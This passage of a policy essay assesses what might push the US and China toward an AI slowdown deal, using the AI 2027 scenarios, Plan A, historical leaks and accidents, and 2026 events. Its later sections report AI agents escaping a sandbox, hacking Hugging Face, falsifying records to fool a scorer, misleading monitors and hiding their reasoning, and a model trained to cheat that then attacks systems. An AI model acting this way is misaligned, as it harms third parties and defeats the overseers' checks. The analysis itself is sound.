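With "Diplomacy" and the hospital scenario added, there are seven routes to a deal. Four involve something frightening about AI itself, whether misalignment, an accident or a jump in capability. Public pressure helps in three: the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Plan A and the hospital scenario. Fear of losing is the main cause in *Situational Awareness* and part of China's motive in Plan A. The prospect of violence between the two countries leads to the deal in the race ending of *AI 2027* and in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A leak appears in one route. None of the seven has the rivals stop because the race has become too expensive.

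The pressure that writers describe in most detail tends to fall on one government. The leak, the committee vote and the election all put pressure on Washington, while *Situational Awareness* puts all its pressure on Beijing. Plan A gives each government its own reasons to sign, which makes it more complete than the others but also requires more things to go right.

Three of the seven routes combine several triggers, and the odds of a deal depend on how they combine. If any one of several events would be enough to start negotiations, each extra event makes a deal more likely. Plan A instead requires four steps in sequence: the scares must make AI the main issue of the election, the winner must prefer a deal with China to the other four plans, Beijing must accept, and both governments must carry out the deal. If each step had a 60 percent chance once the previous ones had happened (an invented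 figure), the whole sequence would have about a 13 percent chance. A detailed story feels more likely as it explains more steps, even though each added step can only lower its probability.

Chains of events are also harder to check against history. There are past cases of leaks, protests and accidents, but hardly any in which a leak led to protests, then an election, then a treaty. The only practical method is to test each link separately, though a link that held in one country may not hold in the other.

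### Does Plan A assume its own trigger?

Friedman argues that Plan A not only takes political change for granted but also mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that each side would want to keep. The two governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects military-linked buildings, and who gets what after the slowdown. Plan A wins China over by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are probably the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. But if the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

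Kokotajlo accepts that sharing algorithms is a serious concession. In the scenario, the United States gets a lasting advantage in computing power in exchange, and he is content to let diplomats adjust the terms. Mowshowitz reports two commentators who doubt that any adjustment would work. They think China might agree to equality but never to a treaty that locked in American superiority, and one of them adds that America will insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no terms would be acceptable to both countries, and no trigger of the usual kind would help. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but replies that many agreements looked impossible for this reason until they were signed, and that a deal would offer large gains once AI is powerful enough.

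The criticism most relevant to triggers is that Plan A relies on what Friedman calls an "awakening" theory of politics. Plan A's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet grasp the importance of superintelligence and will change its position when the stakes become clear. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI within an international body that inspects their research, restricts their armed forces and loosens the Party's control.

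Kokotajlo thinks China's leadership probably does not take loss of control seriously at present and probably believes that time is on its side. He thinks it will not want a deal while it holds both views. Incidents such as the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 might teach it to worry about loss of control. Failing that, he expects it to realise at some point that America's advantage in computing power will keep China behind for as long as it matters. Either change is plausible, but Beijing has to change its mind within a year or so of Washington, and nothing in the scenario ensures that it will.

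Friedman also doubts that an American awakening would be enough, even within America. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear disputes over property, the states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He writes, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." In his view, Plan A assumes that America could suddenly command its industry as China does, and that China would open itself to audits as America might.

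A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggests that the awakening could come and the president could respond without seeking a deal. The reader argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that voters who dislike AI companies may reward the candidate with the simplest answer, which is for the government to take the companies over. Americans once voted to ban alcohol, so drastic measures are not out of character. This seems to be a real gap in the scenario, since even enormous public anger about AI might never lead to talks with Beijing.

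Kokotajlo defends Plan A as a recommendation and says his team never claimed a deal would happen by default. He also believes people underestimate how fast what is politically possible can change. His example is the Trump administration, which opposed all AI regulation but, he says, soon ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model because it feared users could get round the model's safeguards. Mowshowitz cites the Covid pandemic, when governments told people to stay at home and handed out trillions in cash, measures that would have sounded absurd a few months earlier.

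These are good examples of frightened governments reversing themselves, but each government was acting on its own territory, where it needed no rival's agreement and conceded nothing to one. They support the part of the story in which an alarmed American president changes policy, but they are weak evidence that another government would accept the change and that both would submit to inspection.

The scenario assumes wise choices only for America, so its account of China's choices has to be judged as a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's agreement was one of the points the team worked hardest to justify. That answers part of Friedman's criticism, but a reader may fairly ask for evidence that Beijing would also see the need for a deal.

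Readers can find it hard to tell which parts of Plan A are advice and which are forecasts. Richard Ngo, who helped the team improve drafts of the scenario, made this complaint in a critique called *Selective Optimism*, and Mowshowitz found that many other readers had the same difficulty. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

The writers caught at least one missing precondition by working through the plot. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The writers then noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. A missing trigger is much harder to catch this way, because a writer can always add another scare and make it work.

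Friedman would begin with smaller obligations: notifications, hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, limited inspections, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Each would need only a modest trigger, and some might need none. He treats Plan A as a distant point that such measures might reach. But if superintelligence is as close as Plan A predicts, it may arrive while a gradual approach is still at an early stage, such as setting up hotlines.

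### The writers' own odds

Friedman and 80,000 Hours report different odds for Plan A. The host on Lawfare gave a third account, saying that Kokotajlo originally put the odds at 15 percent and raised them to 18 percent after the Hugging Face hack.

The figures are probably consistent with each other. Friedman's 3 to 15 percent is a range across several people, and Kokotajlo's original 15 percent is at the top of it. The 5 to 20 percent in the 80,000 Hours summary covers "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader outcome that should be more likely. That summary's figure also comes from an interview recorded in late July 2026, after the hack, so some of the writers may have raised their estimates by then. Even at 20 percent, there is a four in five chance that nothing like Plan A happens.

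According to Friedman, the writers estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years of being signed. Kokotajlo gives a deal an 18 percent chance, which makes the chance of a deal that is signed and lasts ten years about 9 percent. Using the lowest author estimate, 3 percent, it is less than 2 percent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at around 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

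Kokotajlo's revision after the hack shows how one well-informed forecaster responded to a real warning shot. He cut the probability of Plan D, the all-out race, from 30 to 20 percent, but raised Plan A by only 3 points. The other 7 points went to alternatives that include a short American slowdown, sabotage of China's programme and a negotiated shutdown.

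## Leaks, whistleblowers and defectors

*AI 2027* makes its leak about misalignment plausible well before it happens. OpenBrain cites its systems' skill at AI research as a reason not to inform the public, so outsiders learn about each advance after a longer delay. With that much secrecy, insiders may be the only people able to warn anyone.

An insider's disclosure can lead to a treaty only if people with power at home and the rival government both believe the danger is real. Both governments then have to conclude that a deal is safer than continuing to race.

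Employees may stay silent because they have signed nondisclosure agreements or are waiting for their shares to vest. Those who do speak may have only part of the evidence, which their company can dispute. Foreign governments are even harder to convince, as Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia suggests. Chinese intelligence officers would have to consider whether Washington had planted the story to make China slow down.

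Even a leak that everybody believes can make a deal less likely. Suppose the laggard in the earlier illustration concludes from a leak that the leader will have to stop for months to repair its systems, and that its own chance of winning has risen from 20 to 70 percent. Racing is then worth 30 to it, so it refuses the deal it used to want. With these invented numbers, it would still sign if it thought its own systems were dangerous too and put the chance of catastrophe above about 3.4 percent. A leak therefore gives Beijing a reason to stop if it thinks the flaw affects every advanced system, but a reason to hurry if it thinks one American company has botched its product.

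### Defectors who exposed a rival

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945 with about a hundred documents, which showed that Soviet agents were seeking atomic secrets. Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, soon told President Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee. In November the three men still proposed a United Nations commission to bring atomic energy under international control, even though they knew about the spying.

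The harm came after Gouzenko's story reached the press in February 1946. Congress, which was drafting a law on atomic energy, tightened the secrecy rules so much that the United States stopped sharing most nuclear information even with Britain and Canada. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, got nowhere. Gouzenko's defection explains only part of this, because relations with Moscow were getting worse for many other reasons. But his case shows that a country that is ahead may guard its lead more closely when it learns that a rival is stealing its secrets.

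Vladimir Pasechnik's defection did more for arms control. Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to Paris. He described a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced in a 1972 treaty. Britain and the United States raised this with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, mostly in private, because they had other agreements to negotiate with him and did not want to damage him. A joint British and American team visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 but met denials and obstruction.

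The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme and ordered it to stop. That September, just under three years after Pasechnik's defection, the American, British and Russian governments issued a joint statement that provided for visits to one another's biological sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, the former second in command of the organisation that ran much of the programme, also left for the United States in 1992. He gave Western officials a much fuller picture, but they had already been pressing Moscow for two years, so his defection does not explain why the talks began.

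Experts toured non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but the visits ended when the governments could not agree on rules for military ones. The Russian defence ministry never opened its biological laboratories to the Western teams. Russia wanted equal access in return, and its experts had visited facilities belonging to Pfizer, an American drug company with trade secrets to protect. AI companies would have the same reason to object to Chinese inspectors. Pasechnik's evidence was certainly enough to make London and Washington act, but it is less clear that it influenced Moscow, since the admission came only after a change of leader.

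The lag was much longer after the exposure of Natanz. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant there. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections, so inspectors already had grounds to demand answers. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq that March, which may have frightened Iran's leaders at least as much as the disclosure.

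Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. It signed a detailed agreement with the United States and five other powers only in July 2015, nearly thirteen years after the leak. Heavy sanctions, thousands of new centrifuges and the election of a new Iranian president came in between. The leak contributed somewhat to the talks of 2003, but very little to the limits of 2015. Those limits also applied only to Iran, so the agreement is a poor model for two powers that would each have to give something up.

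Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq was already under orders from the UN Security Council to disarm and let in inspectors. Within weeks the government handed over a huge store of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors learned a great deal and later destroyed a major production plant, but relations with Washington did not improve.

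Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. American officials who argued for war in 2002 and 2003 omitted this claim when they cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide. A rival that has already made up its mind may believe only the parts of a leak that support its view.

Pasechnik, the Iranian exiles and Kamel all exposed breaches of existing obligations. Their information showed inspectors where to look and made denial harder. Gouzenko exposed spying that broke no arms agreement, and his defection did not lead to one. Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a government that has already promised something has less to concede when it is caught cheating. The United States and China have no treaty that limits the power of AI systems, so a Chinese researcher who defected with news of a secret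 superintelligence project would reveal a competitor's progress, as Gouzenko did, and Washington's natural response would be to speed up its own AI development.

### Insiders who exposed their own side

Unlike these defectors, whistleblowers in AI scenarios usually reveal that their own side has built something dangerous, and the hope is that this will frighten the rival too.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, is the best-known person to have exposed his own country's weapons. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published his photographs and account, from which experts estimated that Israel had between 100 and 200 warheads. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His punishment probably did more than the photographs to convince doubters. No agreement followed. Israel, which had never joined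 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still refused to confirm or deny that it had the bomb, and its neighbours had long assumed that it did.

Vanunu revealed an arsenal, which threatened other countries more than his own. A leak about misalignment would be closer to the 1976 disclosure by Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, that nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals in the late 1950s and contaminated a large area. John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known about the accident for years and kept quiet. Western governments were building nuclear plants of their own and had little reason to publicise a disaster that might alarm their voters. A Chinese government investing heavily in AI would have a similar reason to treat an American AI accident as a problem specific to America.

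In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, told a Moscow newspaper that his country had developed a new class of nerve agents, now called Novichok. Diplomats had just finished negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov but dropped the case in 1994. Despite his disclosure, the treaty opened for signature in January 1993 without naming the new agents. Its members did not add them to the list of controlled chemicals until 2019, after a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury that Britain blamed on Russia.

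Edward Snowden's leaks gave China a ready answer to American complaints about its hacking. In June 2013, days before President Obama was due to press Xi Jinping on the subject, newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents on American surveillance. Snowden soon told a Hong Kong newspaper that the United States hacked Chinese targets too. Obama and Xi promised in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but American threats of sanctions explain that promise better than the leaks do.

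In July 1945, seventy scientists on the American atomic bomb project in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging Truman to hold back from using the bomb on Japan and warning of the destruction that might follow if he set the precedent. The petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. After the war, scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy and won it in 1946, in the same law that ended the sharing of atomic information with Britain and Canada. They changed how the United States managed the technology but did not bring it any closer to a deal with the Soviet Union.

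None of these disclosures led rival powers to a binding limit on the thing disclosed, which counts against leaks as a trigger, though not conclusively. A leak about AI could differ from these earlier ones because, as Kokotajlo points out, an AI system might turn on its owners. Nobody has yet leaked convincing evidence of a danger that both sides were about to build for themselves. A writer who uses such a leak as the trigger has to rely on that difference.

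### The open letter and the resignations

Employees of AI companies have so far issued warnings more often than they have leaked secrets. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300.

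The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. This is close to asking for a precondition, since the tools would make a later deal possible without giving either government a new reason to want one.

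The letter offers little evidence of danger. The think tank IFP identifies three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gives no specific justification for any of them. IFP finds empirical support for the first but says the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. It still recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

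IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. There is a case for doing both, but Beijing would consider the two proposals together. A Chinese official who distrusted the United States could easily conclude that it wanted everyone to slow down while it was still ahead. The signature of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helps persuade Americans that the concern is serious, but it might strengthen that suspicion in China.

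Resignations are harder to dismiss as self-interest. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, drew much more attention in September when he quit Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have begun to vest.

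Coxon's claim gained credibility when colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic agreed with him publicly, under their own names. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, publicly recommended the thread.

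But Coxon revealed no hidden accident. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared what competition would lead companies to do later. He also said Anthropic's people understood the stakes but believed they had to win because nobody else would act responsibly. A Chinese reader who believed him could take this as proof that the Americans would not stop.

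The closest parallel to the *AI 2027* leak came in late November, when Axios cited more than two dozen sources describing the kind of behaviour that the fictional leaker exposes. They said that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that in some tests the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders thought that new training should stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

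The immediate consequences were much smaller than in *AI 2027*. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the next year to act. None of the politicians quoted by IBTimes UK proposed talks with China. The leak in *AI 2027* also gives officials a single system to switch off, whereas these anonymous accounts concern several unnamed models.

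Insiders seem to have most influence over their own employers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear being seen as villains by their own staff, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. His examples include a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the government would have needed a court order to halt the training of a dangerous model, and the order would have expired after 45 days. If Wiblin is right about companies' motives, leaks can change corporate policy faster than Congress can. That could slow an American company, but Beijing might then see a chance to catch up.

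### What the law protects

In the United States, an insider who discloses a danger still takes a considerable personal risk. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter employees from going to the federal government. The bill would forbid companies to retaliate against current or former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger to the public.

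Under the bill, employees would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true. This standard matters for misalignment, which an employee may suspect long before anybody can prove it. The bill would pay no rewards, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for securities fraud whistleblowers. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

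In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) cited a new round of firings at OpenAI as evidence that self-policing is risky. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is an advocate as well as a witness.

The bill's sponsors have in mind disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, rather than to newspapers. Officials who learn of a danger privately can raise it with a rival without humiliating anyone, as Britain and the United States did with Pasechnik's evidence. But they can also keep it to themselves. Beijing would see a secret report about an American system only if Washington shared it or Chinese spies stole it, and Beijing might find a stolen copy more convincing.

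### What governments did

Much of Washington's activity in the summer of 2026 began before the employees' open letter of 28 July. The White House announced a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems found by AI on 14 July and had shared draft standards for new models with the companies by 27 July. On 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face hack, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up testing of advanced models before release. Two House members followed on 23 July with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these actions.

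Laws have been slow to follow. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September its sponsor was still hoping for a hearing in November. State legislators who had written three AI safety laws acted without waiting for Congress. In a letter of 4 September, they called recent AI behaviour a warning shot and urged the companies to work together to slow frontier AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

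There was also some movement toward the international effort the employees had asked for. In late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement came two months after both the letter and the hack, and the timing alone cannot show whether either contributed to it. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

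These steps amount to talks and a spoken understanding about weapons, and neither limits the pace of AI development. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In the same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humans might lose control of such systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could try to do both without negotiating with other countries.

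## Demonstrated misalignment and the record of accidents

Most scenarios that start from something frightening about AI depend on officials in Washington and Beijing drawing the same conclusion from it. Governments that learn of a danger from a leak have to trust whoever leaked it. An accident can remove the need for that trust, because they can see the damage for themselves.

For an accident to lead to negotiations, it has to convince both governments that the danger is real and could hurt their own country. Each government also has to believe that its own systems share the flaw, which is the condition writers most easily overlook. Otherwise an accident, like a leak, may only encourage the country that is behind to speed up.

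### From Bikini to Chernobyl

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that the boat must have been inside the zone and that chemicals in the coral dust had probably caused the men's burns. But the crew had carried the ash home to Japan, where chemists could analyse it without US permission.

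Soviet bombs produced the same kind of fallout, so the danger was shared. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing about a month after the explosion. But the Soviet Union tested a comparable type of bomb in 1955, and talks devoted to a test ban did not open until October 1958. The partial ban followed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent during a test at the US Army's nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army compensated the rancher without fully accepting blame. The affair led to awkward questions in Congress, and in 1969 President Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons. That November he renounced biological weapons, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them.

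The sheep deaths may have helped to change American policy, but they are a weak example of an accident producing a ban. Nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and Nixon gave up biological ones. A worldwide ban on chemical weapons came only in 1993. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on them in 1968. The accident can hardly have changed Soviet policy, since the Soviet government signed the 1972 convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded the biological weapons programme that Vladimir Pasechnik later exposed.

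The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 led to much faster agreements. Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until monitors at a Swedish plant picked up the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna adopted two conventions. One obliges its members to warn others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they will help one another afterwards. Both superpowers signed.

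Neither convention closed a reactor. Western officials stressed that their own plants differed from the Soviet design, which lacked the heavy containment building usual in the West. They accepted that Soviet fallout could reach them, but not that their own reactors had the same flaw, and the rules they signed reflected that belief. Countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that Chernobyl had changed how he thought about nuclear war, but American and Soviet negotiators had already resumed talks on nuclear weapons in March 1985, so the accident cannot explain why those talks resumed.

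### A hole in the sky and an outbreak of anthrax

The strongest case for a fast binding limit is the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty from outside the arms race. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in the protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

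The ozone hole met the conditions for a persuasive demonstration unusually well. Any country with the right instrument could measure the ozone overhead, and a CFC molecule did the same damage whoever had made it. But talks were already under way, since governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the British paper reported the hole. And when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, no one had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Scientists released the decisive measurements, taken from aircraft, two weeks later.

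Substitutes for CFCs mattered at least as much as fear. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States had banned most spray-can uses in 1978, and American producers came to support an international limit because they worried that further rules at home would leave their European competitors unrestricted. China joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for the change.

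In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged this account in 1980 but could not disprove it, and Matthew Meselson, a respected American biologist, still found the meat story plausible in the late 1980s. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

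The Soviet government, which owned the laboratory, controlled most of the evidence for thirteen years. The outbreak made the United States more suspicious, and the Soviet Union kept its weapons programme. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but they had no way to check what they received.

### How well the pattern holds

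These cases suggest that accidents lead quickly to notification rules but slowly to limits. The table also includes the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland.

| Accident or discovery | Agreement | Lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | Over 9 years | Binding limit on testing, none on weapons |
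| Palomares, 1966, and Thule, 1968 | US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | 5 years 8 months and 3 years 8 months | Notification |
| Dugway, 1968 | Biological weapons convention, 1972 | 4 years | Binding ban without inspections |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | International guidelines, 1985 | Almost 6 years | Voluntary notification |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Information exchange, 1986 | Over 7 years | Risk management |
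| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years 4 months | Binding limit |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions, 1986 | 5 months | Notification and assistance |

The pattern is weaker than it first appears. Of these accidents, only Chernobyl led to notification rules within a year, and the negotiators could start from guidelines written after Three Mile Island. The bomber crashes could have caused something worse than a meltdown, yet Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other of such accidents only as a by-product of wider arms talks. An accident seems to lead to a quick agreement when somebody has already drafted the text.

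Limits are slower, and each one in the table also left its signatories another way to get most of what they wanted. Countries that stopped testing bombs in the air could test them underground, as the United States had done since 1957. Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and refrigerator makers could switch to other gases.

A government that gave up the race for superintelligence would need a substitute too, most likely the AI it already has. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. That might satisfy a government that mainly wants economic growth, but it offers much less to one that wants a decisive military advantage over its rival.

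### Agents with impossible tasks

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The accident began with 198 tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of them, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and then used flaws in the store to get online.

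OpenAI also invited in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but did so because they thought it would help the group. A few agents refused to take part.

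People disagree over what the break-in meant, though nobody disputes that it happened. Hugging Face detected it independently and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to work out the hidden codes and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would disqualify codes obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI's version of it made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

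Fortune (2026) gives the mildest interpretation, that the models were completing a task and may not have thought of it as cheating. Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes a much darker view in a personal essay. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover by way of the AI company itself. Before the investigation, she too had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys.

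Informed people can therefore agree on nearly every action the agents took and still disagree about how frightened to be, because the case for misalignment rests on what a system was aiming at and what it might do in other circumstances. Radioactive fallout, such as the cloud from Chernobyl, and ozone depletion leave less room for this disagreement because they have no aims to work out.

### Who holds the evidence

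The investigators also depended on OpenAI for almost everything they saw. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were each so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, apparently as small tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

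Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, praise OpenAI's openness and say they know of no important redaction they failed to disclose. But the agreed scope left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should cover the last two, which could take weeks or months. A foreign government would want to know all three before deciding that the danger applied to its own systems.

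Outsiders have the same difficulty when nothing has gone wrong. In the Planned Obsolescence post on Plan A, a METR evaluator says her team had to justify in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

OpenAI behaved far better than the Soviet authorities did over Sverdlovsk. It publicly admitted responsibility the day after it made the connection and gave outsiders more access than it had first planned. Still, a suspicious Chinese government would have to rely on an American company's account for much of what happened, while neither Japan in 1954 nor Sweden in 1986 had to rely on the responsible party in this way.

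### Whether a rival's systems share the flaw

Failures at a second company, Anthropic, are some evidence that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not escaped from it, and they had been told that it was a simulation. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model to which the institute had deliberately given internet access, had also taken unauthorised actions online.

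An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) may be the most useful evidence for persuading a rival. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, and it would give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader.

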